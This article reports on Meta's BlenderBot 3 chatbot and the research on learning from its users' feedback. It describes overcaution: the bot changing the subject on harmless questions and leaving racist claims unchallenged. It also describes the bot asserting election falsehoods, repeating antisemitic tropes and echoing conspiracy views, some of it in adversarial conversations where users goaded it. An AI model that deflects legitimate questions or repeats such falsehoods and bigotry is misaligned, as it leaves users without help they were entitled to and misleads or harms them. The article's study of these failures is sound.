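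The BBC also drew hostile replies from neutral questions. According to University of Illinois' *Talking to meta chatbot*, a partial transcript of the interview, the BBC asked what the bot thought of Zuckerberg. The bot said he had done "a terrible job" of testifying before Congress and, when pressed for its opinion, that he had not helped a divided country. It also told the BBC that he exploited people for money, according to *Meta’s chatbot says the company ‘exploits people’*, The Financial Gazette's reprint of the BBC's story.

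Horwitz noticed that, when asked about Facebook, the bot brought up Cambridge Analytica, the 2018 scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and wrote as if Zuckerberg were still testifying. The present tense may have come from an old news report, either in the model's training data or in its search results.

The user's influence is easiest to see in a test for The Verge. Robertson, in *You can turn Meta's chatbot against Mark Zuckerberg*, opened two browser sessions so that the bot's notes from one would not affect the other. In one, the bot called Zuckerberg unethical. In the other, it said it respected him as an entrepreneur, but after more chat it said it would not trust him with the presidency because he cared too little about privacy. The panel for that reply showed a note about the user: "I am interested in the ethics of Mark Zuckerberg." The user's prompting probably did help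 to turn the bot against him, but Robertson attributed the criticism itself to the many unflattering things people had written about Zuckerberg online.

The notes could also distort what a user had said. Benton posed as a conspiracy theorist for Nieman Lab and said he loved the broadcaster Alex Jones. The bot agreed that Jones seemed "pretty cool", but later mocked him for going bankrupt over defamation suits. Its notes on Benton included the belief that "Craig", the founder of Craigslist, was to blame for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which Benton had never mentioned.

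Some of the complaints about Facebook look like imitations of what people write about themselves. Silicon Republic reported that the bot told Vice its life had been much better since it deleted Facebook. The bot also claimed to have a husband in one conversation and an Asian wife in another. These personal details most likely came from the model's training on human conversations, since a web search about Facebook would not have supplied them.

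### Meta's figures

In a statement on 8 August, Pineau called the offensive replies "painful" but argued that public demos were needed to build robust systems and to close the gap between research and a usable product. Meta AI added the statement to the launch announcement the next day. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages.

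| Users' complaint | Share of messages | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 0.11% | 290 |
| Nonsensical | 1.36% | 3,500 |
| Off topic | 1% | 2,600 |

Government Technology's *How long did it take for Meta's new chatbot to start spewing misinformation?* mistakenly reported the 260,000 messages as conversations. Meta had collected fewer than a third as many conversations. Since each conversation contained several replies, applying the same percentages to 260,000 conversations would have implied far more offensive messages. Ghermezian's *Meta's Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Spews 'Unacceptable' Antisemitic Conspiracy Theory* gave the figures correctly.

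A rate of 0.11% is low, but it meant about 290 flagged messages in the first few days, and one message is enough for a news story. A person who received 20 replies would have had about a 2% chance of seeing a flagged message if they had been spread evenly, but they surely weren't. Someone who asked about American politics was much more likely to get an antisemitic reply than someone who chatted about films, and reporters had good reason to ask about politics. Reporters also published the worst replies, while Pineau's average included all the harmless ones about pets and hobbies.

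The figures may also leave out some of the replies that embarrassed Meta. JTA's reporter admitted to never flagging an inappropriate response, despite being able to after every message. Users who clicked thumbs-down could call a message off-topic, nonsensical, rude or spam-like, or choose "other", but had no separate option for a false statement. A user whom the bot falsely told that Trump was still president might have chosen "nonsensical" or reported nothing.

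### Whether Meta should have released it

Rabbi Abraham Cooper, associate dean of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, told Ghermezian that Meta should have taken steps from the beginning to keep hatred out of its new technology. In a statement quoted by JNS, he said the company should remove the bot until it could block hate. Gruber was astonished that Meta left the bot running while people everywhere were reporting its election falsehoods and antisemitic tropes.

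Meta's spokesperson told the BBC that every user had accepted the site's warning and promised not to provoke the bot. The warning was a fair answer to any claim that Meta had hidden the risk. The promise was a weaker defence, because people could easily sidestep it, as the Futurism writer Al-Sibai pointed out, and because Business Insider and the BBC had got embarrassing replies without provoking the bot.

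Horwitz first called it irresponsible to train models on the open internet and users' messages, but withdrew the charge later in the same Twitter thread because BlenderBot 3 was a demo and not a product. He wrote that a public bot let people see how such models worked and find their flaws before someone tried to build a product. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, also found the case for public testing fair, but worried that a trial limited to the United States would build American biases into later versions.

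Cooper and Pineau were partly arguing about different things. Cooper worried about the harm of adding to the bigotry already online, which better chatbots later would not undo. Pineau was interested in what researchers could learn. Her argument depended on whether Meta could use the conversations to build a safer model, and as of August 2022 it had not yet done so with data from the site.

Meta had left BlenderBot 3 up, but in November 2022 it withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of criticism over biased and inaccurate output. According to Fortune (2023), Meta defended both releases by saying they had produced feedback for improving later systems.

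### The claim that Meta cleaned it up

By 11 August some outlets reported that Meta had solved the problem. Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Meta cleans up new chatbot* (2022) noted that the bot no longer agreed that Jews might control the economy and now replied, "I don't know much about that, sorry. Tell me about some of your hobbies." On 16 August, Ghermezian's *Meta’s Antisemitic Chatbot Highlights Challenges of Toxic Content in Evolving AI Industry* (2022) said the issue "was fixed shortly after" the press reports, but gave no evidence.

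The reply about hobbies is not evidence of a repair either, because the bot had used almost the same words to change the topic in the conversation Nieman Lab published on 8 August, when Benton said the 2020 election was stolen. Meta claimed that flagging "difficult prompts" and other methods had reduced offensive responses by 90%, but Bloomberg had also reported that figure on 8 August, so that reduction cannot be the supposed clean-up.

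Answers about the presidency and the 2020 election offer a better check, because several people asked about them on different days.

| Date | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Business Insider, quoted by Gruber | Trump is president; Biden lost in 2020 |
| 9 August | JTA | Trump is president, but Biden won the popular vote in 2020 |
| 9 August | Gruber | Trump won in 2020, "but only because of voter fraud" |
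| 11 August | JNS | Trump is president; Biden won in 2020 |
| 11 August | JTA | Biden is president, but Trump "will be back soon" |

On 11 August, the bot was still naming the wrong president to some users, and the exchange about "suppressing information" on the Holocaust took place that day. But JTA's reporter found the bot much blander that Thursday than on Tuesday, even when asking some of the same questions, and could not tell whether Meta had intervened. The bot also named the right president to Covucci and refused to talk about Jews. Covucci suspected that Meta had changed some settings.

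They may have been right, since Meta could adjust the filter without retraining the model. But the bot answered partly at random, so a few conversations with it cannot establish that they were right. The claim that Meta had fixed the problem was false.

### Too cautious to be interesting

Other visitors had the opposite complaint. Hammond (2022), in *Spoofing the Blenderbot*, found the bot boring and "sandblasted clean" of anything controversial. When asked what it feared, the bot apologised and offered to talk about exploitation films. It also changed the subject when Robertson mentioned that Amazon owned the streaming site Twitch, which hardly seems a sensitive topic.

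A Cambridge researcher argued in The Conversation that the topic-change reply was a form of complicity because it left racist claims unchallenged. When the researcher typed a racist claim and asked the bot to agree, it said it did not know about that and asked what the user did to relax. The researcher had helped to build a system that answered hate speech with facts, humour or correction. Changing the subject carried less risk of another offensive reply, but it gave the user no reason to think the claim was wrong.

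By January 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT had become very popular, with more than a million users in its first five days. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed that BlenderBot had been boring and told a forum that this was "because it was made safe", according to the Washington Post article *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (Tiku, 2023). He blamed the tepid response on Meta having been "overly careful about content moderation", for example by having the bot change the subject when someone asked about religion.

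The filter accounts for only part of the problem. In the Vox article that Finimize carried, the reporter compared the first answers given by the bot and by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. BlenderBot 3 answered badly when asked whether to put a dog in the refrigerator on a hot day, and the reporter suspected that the question had set off the filter. But the bot also did much worse than GPT-3 on harmless requests, such as explaining gravity to a five-year-old. It even recommended *Room*, a film about a woman whose captor repeatedly rapes her, as suitable for a small child. The reporter asked only a handful of questions, but a less cautious filter would not have improved the answers to the harmless ones.

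Both complaints could be true, because the same filter could block a harmless question about fear and allow a calm but false statement that Trump was president. Loosening the filter would have made the bot less evasive but not better informed.

Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, gave Tiku another explanation for ChatGPT's success. He said OpenAI had spent two years collecting people's feedback on its models' answers, and that its underlying technology was not necessarily better than Meta's or Google's.

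## How users' feedback was collected and how far it could be trusted

Users could rate each of BlenderBot 3's messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they rated only about 4% of them. Meta's researchers had crowdworkers judge some of the rated messages. The crowdworkers agreed with most of the likes but thought about half of the disliked messages were good. The researchers classified about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial. The ratings from those conversations were more reliable than the messages people wrote in them.

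### The feedback buttons

A user who clicked thumbs-up could carry on chatting, while a thumbs-down opened the menu of five reasons. The option for nonsense also covered false statements, so the researchers could not tell from it whether a message was garbled or clear but untrue.

After the user picked a reason, the bot replied with a ready-made apology. Sometimes it also asked what it could have done better, and the user could answer in the chat. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues used the clicks and reasons but not these written answers.

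The website had a window called "Why This Message", which showed how the bot had produced a message. The designers hoped it would encourage feedback. In the version that Behrooz and colleagues studied, the system also posted notices in the chat, separate from the bot's messages, for example to tell users how to find these explanations.

### How many messages received a rating

Meta released more than 353,000 conversations, containing about 6.2 million messages and over 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues analysed a smaller set, ending on 17 November 2022, of 227,637 conversations with about 2.46 million messages from people and 2.76 million from the bot. These conversations averaged 23 messages each.

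In this smaller set, 31% of users rated at least one message, compared with the 25% that Joelle Pineau reported after the first few days. But only 19% of conversations contained any ratings, and those averaged two or three each. The table compares the share of bot messages that users rated in this period with the share Meta AI reported for the small test before the launch.

| Users' rating | Before launch, 3 billion | Before launch, 175 billion | August to November 2022 |
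|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 3.41% | 4.0% | 2.26% |
| Off topic | 1.49% | 1.15% | 0.85% |
| Nonsensical or incorrect | 1.25% | 1.10% | 1.04% |
| Rude or inappropriate | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| Spam | 0.03% | 0.12% | Not listed |
| Other | 0.35% | 0.46% | 0.21% |
| Any rating | 6.6% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Bot messages | 15,088 | 9,197 | 2,762,243 |

The 4.5% may be slightly too high. Elsewhere in their paper, Xu and colleagues count the rated messages by type, and those counts add up to about 107,000, or 3.9% of the bot's messages.

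Before the launch, users flagged the largest version as rude four times as often as the smallest, but this comparison is based on about 15 flags against 6. Meta AI also warned that it had collected the data for the two versions at different times. It misdescribed some of these figures in its launch announcement, writing that 1.1% of users had flagged replies as incorrect or nonsensical, when 1.1% was the share of messages flagged.

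Chatbot users often ignore feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 0.6% of turns.

### Why absorbed users did not rate

Behrooz and colleagues watched 40 people in the United States use BlenderBot 3 in 90-minute remote sessions, paying each person $100. The participants chatted with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and gave a long interview.

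Several participants did not want to interrupt a conversation to judge it. One said they were "into it" while chatting and would not evaluate the bot until afterwards. Another ignored the explanations for the same reason. A better conversation could therefore produce fewer ratings. Participants were most interested in an explanation when the bot had made a mistake or changed the subject awkwardly. If people also rate messages mainly at such moments, the ratings will overrepresent the bot's failures.

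On average, the participants scored their willingness to help the research by giving feedback at nearly 4 out of 5, but more than two-thirds of users on the public site never rated anything. The participants had also just accepted $100 from the researchers, which may have made them reluctant to say no. Behrooz and colleagues suggested that "Why This Message" might affect how often people give feedback, but they measured only participants' stated willingness, not how often they clicked.

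The researchers also tested the effect of giving the bot a simple drawn face, which they showed to half the participants. The table gives average scores out of 5 for some of the thirteen questions they compared. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the face had no effect.

| Question | Without face | With face | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot's emotional awareness | 2.5 | 3.5 | below 0.01 |
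| How engaging the chat was | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| Coherence | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.06 |
| Wish to chat again | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.09 |
| Willingness to give feedback | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.19 |
| Bot's friendliness | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.32 |

Only the effect on emotional awareness is convincing. Even if the face did nothing, thirteen independent comparisons would have about an even chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, so the result for engagement is weak and the one for feedback is weaker. Most participants said they had not noticed the face affecting them, but people can be poor judges of such influences.

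Behrooz and colleagues proposed asking for ratings between topics, or when a user seemed less engaged. They also suggested having the bot ask during the conversation what the user thought of its last reply. They did not test whether either method would produce more ratings or better ones.

### Users' ratings and crowdworkers' judgements

To find out how good the conversations and ratings were, Xu and colleagues showed crowdworkers excerpts and asked whether one message in each was good or bad. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided. The researchers used about 13,000 messages to measure the general quality of the conversations, and added roughly 9,600 bot messages that users had rated.

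The crowdworkers found far more faults than the users had reported. They judged 16.9% of the bot's messages bad, whereas users had disliked 2.2%. They considered 1.1% inappropriate, about eleven times the 0.10% that users had flagged.

But these percentages measure different things, because the crowdworkers had to judge every message in their sample. The users' figure is a share of all the bot's messages, including the 95% or more that nobody rated. Among rated messages alone, users flagged about 2.3% as inappropriate. That figure may be too high as an estimate for all messages, since users probably rate the ones that stand out.

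The 0.10% therefore measures how often users complained, and the crowdworkers' 1.1% is a better estimate of how often the bot wrote something inappropriate. At that rate, the bot would have written about 30,000 inappropriate messages over the whole period. Users flagged 2,272, and the crowdworkers did not agree that all of those were bad.

| Users' rating of the bot's message | Messages judged | Crowdworkers called good | In standard conversations | In adversarial conversations |
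|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 2,965 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 6,207 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Other dislike | 1,390 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Nonsensical | 1,515 | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Off topic | 1,495 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

A thumbs-up added little information, because crowdworkers already thought 82.5% of unrated messages were good. A thumbs-down was more useful, since crowdworkers judged 61.6% of the messages that users called off topic to be bad, compared with 17.5% of unrated ones. But crowdworkers would still have called about 49% of all disliked messages good, if the four reasons for disliking a message are weighted by how often users chose them. A chatbot trained to avoid every reply that users disliked would therefore also learn to avoid many acceptable ones.

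The users may have been right in some of these cases. Crowdworkers were reading someone else's conversation, and might not notice that the bot had misunderstood a question or got a fact wrong, or might miss a stereotype that a member of the group concerned would recognise. Xu and colleagues took the disagreement as a sign that conversation is difficult to judge. Some users may have given false ratings on purpose, but these percentages don't distinguish malice from carelessness or honest disagreement.

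Meta AI had reported better agreement on dislikes before the launch. In that test, which used the 3-billion version, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. However, the researchers counted a message as disliked if even one of the three crowdworkers disliked it. This makes it easier to agree with a user's dislike and harder to agree with a like. If each crowdworker independently had a probability *p* of disliking a message, then

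P(at least one dislikes it) = 1 − (1 − *p*)³,

P(a majority dislikes it) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* = 10%, the first rule would mark 27% of messages as disliked and the second only about 3%. Real crowdworkers' judgements are not independent, because some messages are worse than others, but the two rules would still give different results. So the lower agreement on dislikes after the launch is not evidence that users had become less honest.

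Crowdworkers and users also chose different reasons for why messages were bad. In the early test, crowdworkers labelled 73% of the bot's bad messages off topic and 27% nonsensical, whereas users had chosen the two reasons almost equally often. A reply that makes no sense will often seem off topic too, so a user's choice from the menu doesn't reliably show exactly what went wrong.

### Standard and adversarial conversations

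Xu and colleagues used the website's safety classifier to sort the conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. By this rule, 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial. In their summary they attributed such conversations to about 30% of participants, although the rule classifies conversations, not people.

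The researchers admitted that the 5% cutoff was fairly arbitrary. In a conversation of average length, one flagged message falls just below the cutoff and two exceed it. With a cutoff of 1%, a single flagged message would exceed it in any conversation of fewer than 100 messages. The choice of cutoff greatly affects how hostile the public appears.

| Cutoff | Adversarial share of conversations | Inappropriate human messages in standard conversations | Inappropriate human messages in adversarial conversations |
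|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| 2% | 42% | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 2.6% | 16.2% |

A stricter cutoff leaves fewer inappropriate messages in the standard group, but it also labels many more conversations adversarial because of one remark. Long conversations are especially likely to contain such a remark. With the 1% cutoff, adversarial conversations averaged 31 messages and standard ones averaged 16. With the 5% cutoff, the averages were 25 and 22.

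The adversarial label also does not show who was at fault. The classifier could flag a harmless message by mistake, and an offensive reply from the bot could help push a polite user's conversation over the 5% cutoff. Crowdworkers found nothing inappropriate in more than three-quarters of the human messages in adversarial conversations.

Across all conversations, crowdworkers judged 66.3% of people's messages good, compared with 83.1% of the bot's. In standard conversations the figures were 75.4% for people and 85.5% for the bot, and in adversarial ones they were 45.5% and 77.2%. These figures do not mean that the bot was better at conversation, because crowdworkers marked down 10.7% of the human messages for ignoring what the bot had just written, and someone trying out a chatbot has no obligation to answer its questions.

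It is fairer to compare how often people and the bot wrote inappropriate messages. Crowdworkers judged 10.3% of people's messages inappropriate, compared with 0.59% of the bot's in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Multiplying the bot's rates by its number of messages in each group suggests that about 62% of its inappropriate messages came from adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues thought that users had provoked the bot by goading it or sending it toxic messages. But more than a third of its inappropriate messages came from standard conversations, so keeping hostile users out would not have prevented them all.

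Users rated the bot's messages less often in adversarial conversations than in standard ones, liking 1.5% rather than 2.6% and disliking 1.6% rather than 2.4%. They flagged 0.10% of messages as inappropriate in both, although crowdworkers found inappropriate messages four times as common in adversarial conversations. People who are trying to get an offensive reply have little reason to flag it, so user flags underestimated the problem more in adversarial conversations than in standard ones.

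The ratings these users did give were not nearly as bad as their messages. The share of human messages that crowdworkers called good was 30 percentage points lower in adversarial conversations than in standard ones, but the share of bot messages liked by users that crowdworkers called good was only 11 points lower. Much of that 11-point gap came from the bot's worse replies, since the share of unrated bot messages called good was also 8 points lower. Crowdworkers agreed slightly more often with complaints from adversarial conversations than with those from standard ones when the complaint was that a message was off topic or nonsensical, and less often when it was that the message was inappropriate.

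Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was probably genuine. Someone can insult a chatbot and still rate its answers honestly, so discarding every rating from a rude user would waste useful data. A few people could still have given false ratings consistently without this showing in the averages. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), by Ju, Xu and colleagues, presents methods for finding such users.

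### Whether publicity brought the trolls

Xu and colleagues published no figures for their claim that visitors before the launch were much less adversarial than those who came after the publicity, and the existing early figures do not support it.

Meta AI had already asked crowdworkers to judge people's messages for the technical report that accompanied the launch. They rated 31% of the messages poor and 42% of those rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages. In the later data, from August to November, crowdworkers judged 33.6% of human messages bad and 10.3% inappropriate. The early visitors were slightly ruder by this measure.

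The early sample may have been too small. Ju and colleagues, who gave the same percentages, had crowdworkers label 527 messages from 81 conversations. If the percentages come from that sample, about 70 of the messages were rude. A few abusive visitors could have sent most of them, since Meta AI noticed that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely to send others.

Xu and colleagues also looked at classifier flags and the subjects people raised. Publicity could easily have changed what people wanted to talk about without making them ruder. The classifier might also have flagged more messages about politics even if they were polite. Without figures for the early period, nobody can tell how much each mattered.

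Xu and colleagues wondered whether the website's design had failed to convey that the bot was meant to play a human character, since users of their earlier role-playing game had mostly behaved well. They also wrote that the interface study had found a friendly face could encourage friendly conversations, but the published results do not establish this. The face made almost no difference to how friendly participants thought the bot was, and Behrooz and colleagues reported no measure of how friendly participants were to it.

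### Feedback without the buttons

Users who never click a feedback button may still show in their next message what they thought of a reply. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, trained a classifier to predict whether a person was satisfied with a chatbot's reply. They tested it on 923 BlenderBot 3 messages from 81 conversations on the public site, which crowdworkers had labelled good or bad. Adding the user's next message to the classifier's input raised its balanced F1 score from 64.8 to 71.2.

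The user's next message helped the classifier much more in conversations with crowdworkers than in those on the public site, raising its accuracy from about 75% to 95%. Crowdworkers explained what was wrong after every bad reply, whereas visitors to the public site were free to ignore a mistake or leave. The classifier was also trained only on crowdworkers' conversations, so some of the difference may come from testing it on a kind of conversation it had not seen.

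In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of identifying good bot messages without ratings. They used 3.1 million bot messages that Meta had collected by January 2023. One method counted a message as good if the user replied at all, and another did so if the reply had at least 20 words. A third required a reply of at least five words that a separate program classified as joyful.

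For each rule, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which messages would meet it. The 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 then generated 20 possible replies to a message, and the classifier selected one. Crowdworkers compared the selected reply with the bot's ordinary reply. The table gives the difference between the shares of comparisons the two replies won. The researchers used a language model to check whether the replies were controversial or unfriendly.

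| What the classifier looked for | Advantage over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User's reply is joyful and has at least five words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The 20-word rule produced the replies that people liked most, but also more unfriendly ones. A long message can be enthusiastic or angry, and the rule counts both as praise. Looking for joy in users' messages halved the share of controversial replies, but Pang and colleagues cautioned that this could also discourage serious conversations about injustice or personal misfortune. Choosing replies simply to keep the user talking gave no clear improvement and made the bot the most controversial of all, possibly because people were more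 likely to respond when provoked.

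## Training methods that turn ratings and corrections into better replies

Meta's researchers needed ways to learn from people's reactions to BlenderBot 3's replies, because they could not improve the chatbot just by training it to imitate its users. In experiments with crowdworkers, corrections to a single step in producing a reply, such as the search query, improved chatbots more than corrected replies, written complaints or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did on their own. The public website gave users no way to make such corrections, so the researchers also developed training methods that only need each reply to be labeled good or bad.

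### Why imitating users does not work

Imitation worked in the LIGHT game because the player and the model had the same task: to stay in character and talk. People who treat a chatbot as an assistant ask questions and give instructions, and they do not want the bot to do the same. A model trained to copy the message "Find me a recipe for lentil soup" learns to ask other people for recipes, and the message contains no example of a good answer.

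The researchers could instead learn from what users thought of the bot's replies. The table shows four kinds of feedback on an exchange in which someone asks what is happening in F1. The bot searches for "F1 metric" and explains a statistical measure instead of discussing motor racing.

| Feedback | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Thumbs-down | The reply was bad |
| Written complaint | "Search was the wrong type of F1, not racing!" | What was wrong with it |
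| Corrected reply | An answer about the latest race | What the bot should have said |
| Correction to one step | The search query "Formula 1 news" | Which step failed and what it should have produced |

A thumb takes one click, while a correction takes time and some understanding of how the bot works.

### The FITS study

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023) compared these kinds of feedback using their Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search (FITS) dataset. A first version of the paper came out with BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. All participants were crowdworkers in the United States, and none of the data came from the public website.

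First, 152 crowdworkers suggested topics they would like a chatbot to help with. They listed three tasks for each topic and described how they would tell whether the bot had succeeded. This produced 1,108 types of task, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau or small dog breeds that are less likely to cause allergies.

Crowdworkers then chose one of two tasks and asked a bot to help. They marked every reply good or bad. When a reply was bad, they explained the problem in the chat and chose whether the bot should have searched for something else, made better use of the results or written a different reply. Depending on their choice, they wrote a better query, picked out the useful passage or wrote the reply themselves.

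The bot had to use the new query or passage in its next turn. If the crowdworker had written a better reply, the conversation continued as if the bot had said it. Without this rule, a poor bot could have got stuck on its first mistake. Other crowdworkers judged that 90.4% of the conversations completed the task, but this is weak evidence of the bots' ability, because people had supplied much of what the bots failed to produce.

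The paper reports just over 14,000 conversations, fewer than the 20,000 that Meta announced. Meta may have counted the first of the two collection rounds twice.

The researchers used the feedback to retrain BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters. SeeKeR is a newer Meta model that, like BlenderBot 3, copies a passage from its search results before it writes a reply. Crowdworkers talked to each retrained version and judged its replies.

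| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written complaints | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to steps | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Thumbs, through reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Thumbs, through Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrections to steps and thumbs, through Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

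Every kind of feedback helped both chatbots. Written complaints helped less than corrections, perhaps because the researchers used them indirectly. They trained the model to predict the complaint that would follow a reply, with a marker to distinguish it from a normal turn, and hoped this would also improve the replies.

Compared with corrected replies, step corrections helped SeeKeR more than they helped BlenderBot 2. SeeKeR has a separate step for picking out a passage, which BlenderBot 2 lacks, so the researchers could train SeeKeR directly on the passages crowdworkers chose. Training BlenderBot 2 on step corrections reduced the share of its replies that crowdworkers blamed on the search query from 12.1% to 8.4%, but the share they blamed on its use of the search results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%.

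Step corrections may also have helped more partly because there were more of them. The training data from the first round contained about 12,000 corrections to queries and passages, but only 6,601 corrected replies.

To learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the researchers trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad. Reranking uses this model to pick the best of several candidate replies, so it cannot help when all of them are bad. The researchers also tried training BlenderBot 2 on its own highest-scoring candidates. This raised its share of good replies to 36.4%, but crowdworkers' average rating of whole conversations fell from 3.09 to 2.83 out of 5. Director, a method that affects the choice of each word, did better than reranking for both chatbots.

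Even the best version of BlenderBot 2 gave a good reply less than half the time. On the same test, the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, which had trained on the step corrections, scored 64.8%. OPT-175B, given a few examples to follow, scored 43.0%. Xu and colleagues concluded that feedback on small models can improve much larger ones. If so, a laboratory could keep using old feedback as its models grew. But BlenderBot 3 had also trained on many other conversations that were not used to train OPT-175B, so the comparison does not show how much of the 21.8-point difference came from the feedback.

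A second round of collection and training brought a small further gain, which the researchers measured only by how closely SeeKeR's replies matched the wording of people's corrections.

Xu and colleagues warned that asking the public for detailed corrections might drive people away, and thought that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or natural complaints might work best on a public site. BlenderBot 3's website collected those signals, but in the FITS study they produced smaller gains than corrections to individual steps.

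### Director

In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) added a second output to a language model. The usual output gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the new one estimates how likely each token is to be acceptable at that point in the text. They trained the first output on ordinary text and the second on examples labelled good or bad. Both outputs share the rest of the model.

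To choose the next word *x*, Director multiplies the two probabilities:

P(*x*) = (1/*Z*) × P_language(*x*) × P_acceptable(*x*)^*γ*

*Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The power *γ* determines how much influence the second output has. At *γ* = 0, Director behaves like an ordinary language model.

Suppose the bot has written "You are" and is choosing between only "stupid" and "right" as the next word. The first output gives "stupid" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. The second output gives "stupid" a 0.5 chance of being acceptable and "right" a 0.9 chance. With *γ* = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.66, gives final probabilities of about 0.45 for "stupid" and 0.55 for "right".

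| *γ* | "stupid" | "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 7% | 93% |

A high power makes the model very unlikely to use a word, even if the doubt about that word is mild. Arora and colleagues used a power of 5 in their best model for avoiding offensive language, but only 1 in their best model for avoiding contradictions.

They tested Director on a 400-million-parameter version of the first BlenderBot by having it respond to toxic comments from Wikipedia. A safety classifier judged 60.7% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 74.6% with reranking and 90.3% with Director. Human judges, who reviewed replies to a sample of 150 comments, rated fewer of them safe, with 107 (71%) for Director and 54 (36%) for the original model. Some of Director's safe replies were also more generic and less relevant to what the person had written.

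Director is fast because it scores every possible next word at once. It took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the original model. FUDGE, an older method in which a separate classifier checks the ten most likely words at each step, took 2 seconds.

According to Meta AI's technical report, the launched version of BlenderBot 3 used the step corrections from the FITS study "but not yet" Director, which the researchers expected to use in the next release. Readers of Meta AI's launch announcement could easily think that the public bot already used Director. The announcement said "Our approach uses a new learning algorithm called Director" and that the researchers had combined it with SeeKeR.

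### The Cringe loss

For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues instead chose the Cringe loss (ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration), which does not require a second output and so can train an existing model without changing its architecture. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from what its developers want, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presented this one as a way to train on replies that people or a classifier had marked as bad.

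The simplest way to discourage a bad reply is to lower the probability of each of its words. But this raises the probability of other words, which may be rare or nonsensical. The Cringe loss avoids this by comparing each word of the bad reply with an alternative to which the model already assigns a high probability.

Suppose a user asks for a quiet place to visit and dislikes the reply "Try Venice". For the word "Venice", the method takes the model's five likeliest other words and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Say it picks "Ghent". If *s*⁺ is the model's score for "Ghent" and *s*⁻ is its score for "Venice", the loss is

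−log(exp(*s*⁺) / (exp(*s*⁺) + exp(*s*⁻))).

With *s*⁺ = 2 and *s*⁻ = 3, the model is more likely to produce "Venice" than "Ghent", and the loss is 1.31. If training lowers the score for "Venice" to 0 while "Ghent" stays at 2, the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore pushes a word's score down less strongly once it is well below the alternative's.

Ordinary training on the good replies makes their words more likely. To get the total loss, the developers multiply the Cringe loss by a weight they choose and add it to the ordinary loss. They can then repeat the process by having the retrained model write new replies, using a classifier to label them good or bad, and training the model on these as well.

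Adolphs and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of toxic comments as Director. One round of training raised the share of safe replies from 59.4% to 94.5%, about the same as Director's 95.2% in their version of the test. A second round raised it to 99.9%. The classifier that measured this had also labelled the replies for the second round, so its score was not an independent check. However, Perspective API, which was not used in training, also rated 99.9% of the replies safe.

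The gains on the FITS data were smaller. The researchers scored replies from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the ones people had written. BlenderBot 2 scored 14.9 without the feedback, 16.8 with Director and 17.8 with the Cringe loss. The second round did not change the overall score, and on unfamiliar topics the score fell from 18.4 to 17.8.

### The limits of a bad label

The Cringe loss can only teach a model what not to say, because the alternative word comes from the model itself and may be wrong. In the example, the method could just as easily have picked "Paris". It also penalises the harmless word "Try", because a thumbs-down applies to the whole reply.

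In one example from Adolphs and colleagues, a person asked for a good destination that not many people go to. BlenderBot 2 avoided the question by asking about the person's favourite trip. After two rounds of training with the Cringe loss, the bot answered, but it named Rome, London, Venice and Santorini as "non-tourist destinations".

Adolphs and colleagues acknowledged that the method needs a model already good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. They also assumed honest labels, which users of a public website may not provide.

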